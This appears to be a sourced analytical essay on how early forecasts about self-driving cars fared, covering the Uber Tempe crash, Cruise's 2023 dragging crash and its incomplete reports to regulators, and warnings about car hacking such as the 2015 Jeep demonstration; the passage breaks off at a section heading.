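Cummings gave no date, so a critic could call her forecast premature but never wrong. She gave no death rate either, so the forecast fits a safe technology as well as a dangerous one. Cars ten times safer than human drivers would still kill about 3,800 people a year if they replaced every vehicle in the United States. Urmson could have agreed with her without changing his own testimony. And because she named no mechanism in that sentence, a death from any cause would confirm the forecast.

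It is also unclear what the forecast meant by "this technology." If it included driver assistance, the forecast came true within eight weeks, when Joshua Brown died in Florida. It may already have been true when it was made, because Gao Yaning had died in China that January when his Tesla hit a street sweeper. His father later sued, saying that Autopilot was on.

The forecast would have been much bolder if it had included a date. Google's cars were driving about 15,000 miles a week in autonomous mode, according to Nextgov's *Can Google’s Driverless Car Project Survive a Fatal Accident?* (2016), first published in The Atlantic. At that rate, the cars would have needed 120 years to drive 94 million miles, the average distance Americans drove per road death. Anyone who expected a death within two years had to believe that test mileage would grow enormously or that the cars were far more dangerous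 than human drivers.

Mileage had grown by the time of the Tempe crash. Axios' *Uber crash could put brakes on self-driving cars* (2018) quoted an estimate that all developers together had driven less than 10 to 20 million miles. At the national death rate, the chance of at least one death over that distance is between 10% and 19%. Cummings did not forecast a death by March 2018, though such a forecast would have been both risky and correct. As with Brown's death, we can infer very little about the true rate from a single event. It could have been anywhere from one death in about 2 million miles to one in about 800 million.

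### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a laser scanner, radars, cameras and its own driving software. Uber was developing it to run without a driver, but during tests a safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when the software failed. On the night of the crash, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. She was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile route, and the software had been driving for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and the street lights were on. Shortly before 10 p.m., Herzberg began crossing North Mill Avenue from the median, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

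The fullest account of what followed is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other. It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in traffic. But whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still.

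| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Herzberg's class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, and not in the Volvo's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the Volvo's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the left lane |
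| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed movement across the road, and treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict a direction, the prediction was wrong because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow the lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted her crossing, because Uber had not programmed it to assume that pedestrians outside crosswalks were trying to cross. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's measured speed, and only if it kept classifying them as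 a pedestrian.

With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to act during that second, but the car didn't alert her that it had begun. When the second ended, the software could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the Volvo hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after. The car had lost a little speed before the crash only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

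Removing the one-second delay would not have helped much by itself. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the Volvo could manage on that road, but it had to build up to that rate gradually. This took 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds were left. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had braked within those limits throughout that time, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. With the Volvo's full braking and no delay, the car would have stopped in about 68 feet, within the roughly 73 feet available.

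The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber's setup switched both off whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

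Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the spot where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators she had been using Uber's tablet, but its log recorded no activity. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber staff while the show played, according to Fox News (2023).

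An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. In a test at the site four nights later, a police officer spotted a stand-in with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so 637 feet is a high estimate of how far away an ordinary driver could have seen Herzberg. But the NTSB also found that the road was much better lit than it looked in the car's video.

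### The NTSB's findings

The probable cause, the NTSB concluded, was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. It listed five contributing factors:

- Uber's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate.
- Uber did not supervise its safety drivers effectively.
- Uber lacked adequate ways to counter automation complacency.
- Herzberg, impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk.
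- Arizona's transportation department did too little to oversee testing.

The agency attributed Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. A camera recorded each safety driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule in under a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

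Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's mistakes. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let the company run more cars. That person no longer had a colleague who might have noticed a hazard or objected to a television show playing during the drive.

Arizona had required almost nothing of Uber. A 2015 order from the governor allowed companies to test cars with or without a person inside and did not require them to apply. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required developers to submit a written statement of compliance only if they tested with nobody in the car. At the federal level, NHTSA only invited companies to describe their safety measures and did not evaluate what they sent. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had sent a description, while California alone had issued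 62 permits for testing with a safety driver.

Herzberg's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. Arizona law required her to give way, signs directed people to the crosswalk, and the methamphetamine in her blood may have affected her judgment. But the median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, and Uber's safety drivers said they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

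### What people had foreseen and what they had missed

Cummings and Urmson had both warned that people stop watching automation that rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. That inference is reasonable, but her gaze was measured on only one trip, so it's unclear whether her attention had declined over repeated trips or had been poor from the start.

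The crash fits the warning about inattention well, but it counts against a remedy that some of the same critics favoured. Cummings had supported California's proposal to keep a human in the driver's seat. At the time of the hearing, Consumer Watchdog cited the 341 times drivers had to take over Google's cars as proof that people must be able to intervene. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake pedal, three weeks of training and a legal duty to pay attention. But no one was checking that she watched the road, so having her in the seat did not prevent the crash.

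Cummings was also right to doubt that NHTSA was ready to oversee the cars. The NTSB found in 2019 that NHTSA still had no standards or test procedures for driverless systems.

Her warnings about bad weather and unreliable sensors did not apply. The night was clear, the sensors worked, and the car detected Herzberg early enough for an alert driver to have stopped. But the software misinterpreted the detections, tracking her for more than five seconds without predicting that she would cross the road. Nothing in the 2016 testimony covered this kind of failure. Uber's staff had partly anticipated it, since the company trained safety drivers with motorised dummies that stepped out away from crosswalks, but it had not prepared the software for jaywalkers.

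Uber had also removed its own backups, which the witnesses at the hearing had not described. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking, limited its own and removed the second person. It had a technical or practical reason for each change, but together they left one person as the only real protection. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, also saw complacency in Uber's decision that it could do without a dedicated observer because things were going well. Uber's record could easily have encouraged that, since in the 37 earlier crashes and incidents since September 2016, other vehicles had hit the test car 33 times and the test car had hit something only twice. Forecasters had considered complacency in people behind the wheel, but it seems to have affected the managers as well.

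Twenty months after the crash, with the full record in front of him, Landsberg wrote that the events were "predictable except for the exact time and place". In 2016 the inattentive driver and the weak rules were predictable, but the combination that killed Herzberg was much less so.

### The halt that did not come

Others shared Cummings's fear of what a first death would do to the industry. The Atlantic article that Nextgov republished warned that a fatal accident "could doom the entire effort". Its author had interviewed dozens of researchers and engineers, and almost all raised the same worry about the first death for which a self-driving car was to blame. *After fatality, autonomous car development may speed up* (Messner, 2016) suggested the opposite after Brown's death.

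The Tempe crash was a better test of the prediction than Brown's death, because developers of driverless cars could dismiss Autopilot as a different product. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in Insurance Journal's *Driverless Vehicle Makers Reach Feared Crossroad with Uber Fatality* (2018), pointed out that Brown had bought and used the car that killed him, whereas Herzberg was an ordinary person hit by a vehicle under Uber's control. In the same article, Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, predicted that the crash would set consumer confidence back "years if not decades".

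Uber halted its programme after the crash, suspending tests in Phoenix, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto, as MIT Technology Review's *What Uber’s fatal accident could mean for the autonomous-car industry* (2018) reported the next day. Arizona's governor barred Uber from testing in the state a week later, and in May the company closed its Tempe operation. Testing resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in the car. By then Uber had a safety department, live monitoring of drivers' attention, and software that kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object. In December 2020 Uber agreed to hand the division to Aurora, which later ran driverless trucks in Texas, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. The crash was one reason for the deal, along with the division's heavy losses and the pandemic's severe damage to Uber's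 main business.

The crash barely interrupted testing by Uber's rivals. Toyota and Nvidia paused tests on public roads for a time. Waymo was already carrying volunteers without safety drivers in Chandler, 14 miles from the crash, and a city representative told reporters that Chandler had no plans to change that. In December 2018 Waymo started charging for rides in the Phoenix suburbs, with safety drivers at first, and in 2020 it opened driverless rides to the public there.

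Officials did not impose a general halt to testing. In April 2018, weeks after the crash, California extended its rules to cover cars with nobody inside. Pennsylvania issued stricter guidance that July, and its officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it, but applying for a permit remained voluntary. Arizona had not changed its testing requirements by November 2019. In Congress, a bill to let testing proceed with little federal oversight died at the end of 2018, though Axios had described it as stalled before Herzberg's death. The Senate was still discussing legislation in February 2026, when Senator Cantwell wondered whether a transportation bill was the right place for it (*Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement*, 2026).

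According to Insurance Journal, leaders at Alphabet, Waymo's parent, had worried for years that a death or a competitor's reckless testing would lead to overbearing rules. They were right about the competitor, but the rules they feared did not follow. One likely reason is that the details of the crash made it easy to blame Uber in particular. California's suspension of Cruise in 2023 also applied to only one company, while others kept driving.

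### Public opinion

Fear of driverless cars rose after the crash, according to surveys by AAA, the American motoring association. The share of US drivers who said they would be too afraid to ride in one had fallen from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*), but was back up to 73% by the following spring (Hawkins, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*). Herzberg's death can't explain the whole rise, because Walter Huang died in his Tesla five days after her. Fear had also been higher a year earlier, before any self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian.

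Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reported that the figure was still 71%. AAA's later surveys put it at about 55% in 2021 and 2022 and at 68% in 2023, so Levine was roughly right to say "years" but not "decades". Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reported that six in ten drivers in the 2025 survey were afraid and 13% would trust the car. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that people grew less comfortable with robotaxis over those years but more comfortable with driverless trains.

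Robotaxis spread despite public fear. The industry needed only permission from a few states and enough willing passengers to fill its cars. Thirteen percent of American drivers is about 30 million people, far more than a few thousand robotaxis can carry. People who expected fear to stop the industry seem to have assumed that it needed most of the public on its side.

### The case against the safety driver

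Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of a year in prison, according to the Las Vegas television station KTNV. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). Under the plea agreement, the conviction could become a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

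The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had anticipated this kind of outcome in 2016. She used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Vasquez only partly fits this description, because she had the means to stop the car and was breaking a rule she knew. But she was the only person prosecutors charged, even though Uber had designed the software, switched off the Volvo's emergency braking and put her in the car alone.

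## Cruise's suspension in San Francisco

Five and a half years after the Uber crash in Tempe, a Cruise car ran over a woman in San Francisco. Nobody was inside the car, whereas the Uber had carried a person who could have stopped it. A human driver had first hit the woman and thrown her in front of the Cruise car. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise, which General Motors had bought in 2016, had been charging for driverless rides in the city since June 2022. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had not told state officials what its car did after the impact.

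### The crash

Most of what outsiders know comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a state regulator, with many of Exponent's technical pages blacked out. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and added the safety criticism that both firms had excluded from their investigations.

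At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan Sentra were waiting side by side at a red light at 5th and Market Streets. After the light turned green, the woman started across the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

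| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 |
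| 1.78 | It stops on top of her | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again, dragging her | up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the software had to order braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so a car that waited for her to land would have had to brake immediately. But the car's cameras had recorded the Nissan hitting her two seconds earlier, when the car was still more than 70 feet away and needed about 22 feet to stop. Exponent's own figures are hard to reconcile with its statement that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact.

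Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, Cruise's software had predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. It checked those paths only against the Cruise car's own route, not against each other. Koopman also objected that the Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, although California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks.

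A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. According to Exponent, drivers usually take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and more than another second to brake. So the first impact doesn't show that the car was worse than a human driver, though it counts against the industry's claim that computers react faster. But the car then dragged her, and Exponent accepted that an attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

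### Why the car pulled over

Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision based on what they hit and where on the car the impact occurred. After hitting a person head-on, the car was meant to make an emergency stop and stay put. The software rated a side impact as less severe and responded by pulling the car over to the edge of the road.

The software located the impact using the object's last tracked position. The woman was lying on the road, so close and so low that the car's body hid most of her from the laser scanners. They could detect only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and directed the car to pull over.

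Even then the car should not have moved, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the stored map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, and the software calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

In Tempe, Uber's software had repeatedly reclassified the object it was tracking. Cruise's software had the same problem before the impact, but this made no difference afterwards because the software treated anything it hit that wasn't a vehicle as a person. It had no reliable way to detect a person underneath the car. A side camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify them. The car stopped after 20 feet only because her body held back a rear wheel and the mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a fault response. Otherwise it might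 have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Pulling over is a sensible default for most faults, because a driverless car that stops in traffic blocks the road and may cause another crash. California requires the cars to be able to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition" by themselves. Koopman pointed out that the term means only a stable stop, which need not carry minimal risk. He suspected that public anger about stranded robotaxis had pushed Cruise toward moving its cars out of the way quickly. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because Exponent's description of the design reasons is redacted.

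Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who could see and hear what happened around its cars. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. One later recalled hearing the bumps. Koopman argued that a car should wait for remote staff after any collision, and that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. The Tempe crash gives reason to doubt that a safety driver would have prevented the first impact. But even a distracted one would have felt the car run over someone, and could have kept it from moving again.

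### What Cruise showed and what it left out

Cruise learned of the dragging overnight. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood behind the car. At 3:45 a.m. engineer Matt Wood told colleagues in the company's chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Senior managers discussed it at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45, and more than 100 employees knew before Cruise first briefed officials that morning.

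The managers were preoccupied with the news coverage. Early reports had blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement did not mention it. In response, Cruise's press staff had shown reporters a 21-second video that ended around the moment the Cruise car hit the woman, and told them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately". The staff didn't know that line was false when they drafted it soon after midnight. Senior press staff knew by 7 a.m., but the team kept giving it to reporters into the afternoon. The team's chief wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

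For officials, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, and then to wait for questions.

| Audience | What happened on 3 October | Cruise supplied the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Video with connection trouble, no discussion of the dragging | No request for more |
| NHTSA | Video cut out, no discussion of the dragging | 3 October, after the meeting |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed video, no discussion of the dragging | 13 October |
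| California Public Utilities Commission | Phone call, no mention of the dragging | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video several times, and Cruise confirmed the movement when asked | Played at the meeting |

Before the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer had called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. Wood's home internet connection kept failing during the meeting. At least two participants remembered that he paused the video at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Someone then said that moving a car with a person trapped under it would be the worst thing to do, probably referring to the rescue. Participants disagree about whether Wood or a regulator said it first. Nobody from Cruise added that the car had moved with the person trapped under it.

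The DMV, which issues the permits for driverless cars, insisted that the video it saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and a search of Wood's computer didn't settle it. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably tried to play the full video and that the connection had probably kept the DMV from seeing the end. Either way, Cruise employees knew about the dragging and didn't mention it. One interviewee reported that a participant said afterwards something like "we dodged a bullet".

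The two written reports that Cruise sent NHTSA on 3 and 10 October also omitted the dragging, although the agency's rules called for details of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise had left the drafting to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging. Two managers had to approve the first report, and nobody reviewed the second. Only the third report, on 3 November, included the dragging, after GM had pressed for it. By then it was public, because Forbes had reported it on 6 October after a city politician told the magazine.

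### The suspension and the penalties

The California DMV issued its *Order of Suspension* (2023) on 24 October after determining that Cruise's cars were not safe for the public's operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV had learned of the second movement from another agency, which Transport Topics identified as NHTSA. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*.

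California suspended Cruise for how its car behaved as well as for what the company left out of its account of the crash. Even if Cruise had described everything on the first morning, it might have lost its permits because the car drove off with a person underneath. Koopman thought the poor disclosure was arguably the main reason for the shutdown. The officials' anger fits his view, since one from the highway patrol said they felt they had been "punked", but the DMV listed the car's behavior first.

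Cruise's engineers had asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his deputy decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". After the suspension, the company stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled all 950 cars for new software. Vogt resigned in November, and Cruise cut 24% of its staff in December.

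Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Its best argument was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the same afternoon, which would have been unlikely if Cruise were trying to hide it from the DMV. But the firm had not interviewed any regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, noted that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

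Three settlements followed in 2024:

- The Utilities Commission approved a penalty of $112,500 in June. Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- NHTSA announced a civil penalty of $1.5 million on 30 September, as Fortune (2024) reported.
- Federal prosecutors announced a criminal fine of $500,000 on 14 November. They agreed to defer prosecution for three years, according to Claims Journal (2024), on terms that included cooperation and annual reports.

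The criminal case makes the law firm's finding on intent harder to accept. Cruise was charged with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, and admitted doing so, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company may admit this to avoid a trial, and the admission concerns the written report, so it doesn't settle what happened in the meeting with the DMV. But in its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise acknowledged finding four other crash reports that lacked necessary details about what its software had done.

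### Was Cruise failing anyway?

On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to build up the business. It planned to merge Cruise's technical staff into its own driver-assistance work. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which can't have mattered much to GM, since it had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

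There is a good case that Cruise's money would have run out even without the crash. The company lost about $1.9 billion in 2022, before the crash, and about $2.7 billion in 2023. Argo AI, a rival funded by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022 without any comparable scandal. Cruise was also expanding fast. In August 2023 the Utilities Commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet there. The city had wanted the state to set safety requirements first and expand the service in steps, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023), published on the day of the suspension.

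Neither the losses nor the reporting scandal alone explains when GM quit. GM had tolerated the losses for years, and Cruise was still trying to grow when the crash happened. The DMV's director watched the disputed video at Cruise's offices during a visit he had already arranged to discuss a larger fleet. Even after the scandal, GM put another $850 million into Cruise in June 2024, and it quit only after Cruise had settled with the federal authorities.

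Cruise probably failed because of both the suspension and its losses. The suspension stopped Cruise's driverless passenger service, which never resumed. Over the next year, Waymo grew to about 150,000 paid rides a week, and GM had to decide whether to spend billions more on catching up. Cruise would probably have survived the suspension if it had been profitable. Haste may have contributed to both problems, since a company seeking permission to expand had a strong reason not to dwell on the worst part of a crash. This is an inference about motive that Quinn Emanuel did not draw.

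### The early warnings about secrecy

Nobody around 2015 seems to have predicted that a robotaxi company would lose its permits over its account of a crash. The witnesses at the 2016 Senate hearing also did not describe a car that would hit someone, stop and then drive on. Koopman noted that even after this had happened, Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

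However, critics had warned more broadly that the companies should not be left to decide what the public learned. Cummings opposed any certification until the companies disclosed how they tested, and she doubted that NHTSA had the staff to oversee them. In the spring of 2015 the Associated Press revealed that self-driving cars had been in accidents in California and that the state was keeping the details confidential. Consumer Watchdog pressed Google to release its accident reports, and that June Google began publishing monthly summaries.

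These critics were right about how a company could keep evidence of a crash from regulators. The best evidence of what happened at 5th and Market was on Cruise's own cameras. The DMV first saw the video over an employee's unreliable internet connection, and no one pointed out the dragging. The critics did not name a company or a date, or forecast a collapse. The secrecy was less effective than they might have feared, since the press reported the dragging within four days.

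They also helped make the case for the kind of rule that Cruise broke. In 2016 NHTSA relied on companies to volunteer safety information, but in 2021 it ordered them to report crashes. Without that order, there would have been no false crash report to punish. But the companies still write the reports themselves. California's crash form has a section for describing what happened, but Cruise concluded that it didn't have to file one. It read the requirement as covering cars on a testing permit, and this car was on a permit for public service, so under Cruise's reading a company owed the state less detail about a crash once it was carrying paying passengers.

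A forecaster in 2015 could have used the car industry's history to make a more specific prediction, that some maker of self-driving cars would probably withhold information from a regulator sooner or later. NHTSA had fined GM itself $35 million for failing to report a safety defect on time (NHTSA 2014), and in September 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Cruise ran largely independently of GM, according to Quinn Emanuel, so the 2014 fine is better evidence about the industry than about Cruise's own managers.

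## The hacking attacks that were expected

Few people around 2015 foresaw a scandal like Cruise's, but many expected attackers to take over cars remotely and crash them. The FBI, security researchers and journalists gave versions of this warning, and in surveys the public ranked hacking among its biggest worries about self-driving cars. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly traced an injury or death to a malicious remote takeover of a moving car. The reason is much harder to establish, as is whether the danger has passed.

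### The FBI report

In July 2014 the Guardian published parts of a two-page FBI report that it had obtained through a public records request. The FBI's analysts expected self-driving cars to be "game changing" for both police and criminals. They wrote that autonomy would open up "ways for a car to be more of a potential lethal weapon", according to *FBI warns driverless cars could be ‘lethal weapons’*, the Guardian's story as carried by The Irish Times. A criminal in a self-driving car would have both hands free, for example to shoot at pursuers. The analysts also expected police to tail suspects more easily and to crash less often on the way to emergencies.

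The passages that the Guardian quoted concern what a car's own users might do with it, and none mentions hacking. The warning changed as others repeated it. Government Technology's *FBI Says Autonomous Vehicles Could Be Lethal Weapons* (2014) said the FBI thought the cars were "at risk to be hacked". The FBI later warned about hacking in a bulletin on 17 March 2016, two days after the Senate hearing. The FBI also noted in the bulletin that there had been no reported incidents, according to a commentary from RSIS (2016), a security studies institute in Singapore.

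The predicted use of self-driving cars as getaway cars has come closest to happening. Early in 2026 a thief took a Waymo to a yoga studio in San Francisco, left it waiting outside, and rode away in it with stolen men's shorts. By the time police sent Waymo a search warrant in April, the company had deleted the video from inside the car. The outside cameras blur faces, and the account details didn't lead police to a suspect, according to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026). In Los Angeles in 2025, police forced a Waymo to the side of the road and arrested a passenger who had fled a grocery store theft. The FBI's analysts had in mind high-speed chases, but a robotaxi that obeys the speed limit is poorly suited to those. They partly anticipated this, writing that self-driving cars would struggle with evasive driving.

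### Lin's dissent on car bombs

Other readers of the FBI report worried about car bombs, although the analysts had not mentioned them directly. In *Don't fear the robot car bomb*, Patrick Lin (2014), a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, took the worry seriously before arguing against it. He noted that vehicle bombs had killed or injured about 4,000 people worldwide in the first half of 2014. More people might be willing to attack if a bomber no longer had to die.

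Lin replied that martyrdom is part of the reward for some fighters, so a car that spares their lives offers them little. He added that terrorists had far easier ways to cause havoc in the United States, according to *Selectable Ethics For Robotic Cars*, a summary of his essay that Lasrick (2014) posted on the discussion site Slashdot. One reader objected that suicide bombers are rare and expensive to train, so militant groups would gladly replace them with machines, though the reader expected these to be small, cheap drones.

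Islamic State did show some interest in cars with no driver inside. Abdul Rahman (2016), in *Threats of Driverless Vehicles*, the same RSIS commentary, cited a Sky News report that the group had tested a driverless car bomb. Sky's footage showed remote-controlled cars with heated mannequins at the wheel, and remote control is a much older idea than self-driving. Black (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, relayed a claim by the Finnish security firm F-Secure that it had "concrete evidence" of the group considering self-driving cars for bombings and for ramming crowds.

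No such attack seems to have followed. The men who drove into crowds in Nice, Berlin, London and New York in 2016 and 2017 steered the vehicles themselves, as did the man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. Islamic State did use many small drones to drop grenades on soldiers around Mosul. Lin and the reader who disagreed with him both forecast better than the people who feared robot car bombs, because they asked what else an attacker could do with the same money and effort.

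### The Jeep demonstration

The warning about remote takeovers had much better evidence. In 2010 researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed that they could stop a car's engine and disable its brakes through its electronics, and in 2011 they published experiments in which they did this remotely. In 2013 Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive plugged a laptop into a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape and made them brake suddenly or steer into oncoming traffic. Carmakers objected that this attack required physical access to the car. Miller told Scientific American that this was why he and Valasek set out to do it remotely (*Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls*, 2015).

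In July 2015 Andy Greenberg, a writer for Wired, agreed to drive a Jeep Cherokee near St. Louis while Miller and Valasek attacked it from miles away. PBS described how they blasted the air vents, turned up the music and ran the wipers before the car lost power on the highway, with trucks speeding past. They had disabled the transmission. Later, in an empty lot, they cut the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch. They could turn the steering wheel only in reverse, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). They reached the controls through the entertainment system, which was connected to a mobile phone network.

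The Jeep was an ordinary car with a human driver. It was vulnerable because it had an internet connection and its computers could operate the brakes and transmission. Driverless cars have both features, but so did a growing share of cars without self-driving software. Greenberg managed to steer his crippled Jeep off the highway, whereas a driverless car may have nobody aboard who could do the same. The demonstration proved that a remote takeover was possible, but it was evidence about connected cars in general, and it didn't show how many people would want to attempt one.

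Miller and Valasek had told Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, about their work the previous October. Wired published its story on 21 July, and by 23 July the company had blocked the attack within the mobile network, which required no action from owners. The company first offered a software update for 471,000 vehicles. NHTSA pressed it to do more, and on 24 July it recalled 1.4 million. *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking* (Krisher, 2015) reported that owners would receive the update on a USB drive and that the company knew of no problems on the road apart from the test.

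That month NHTSA also fined Fiat Chrysler $105 million, but for mishandling earlier recalls. Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to set national cybersecurity standards for cars, but Congress never passed it.

### What the public feared

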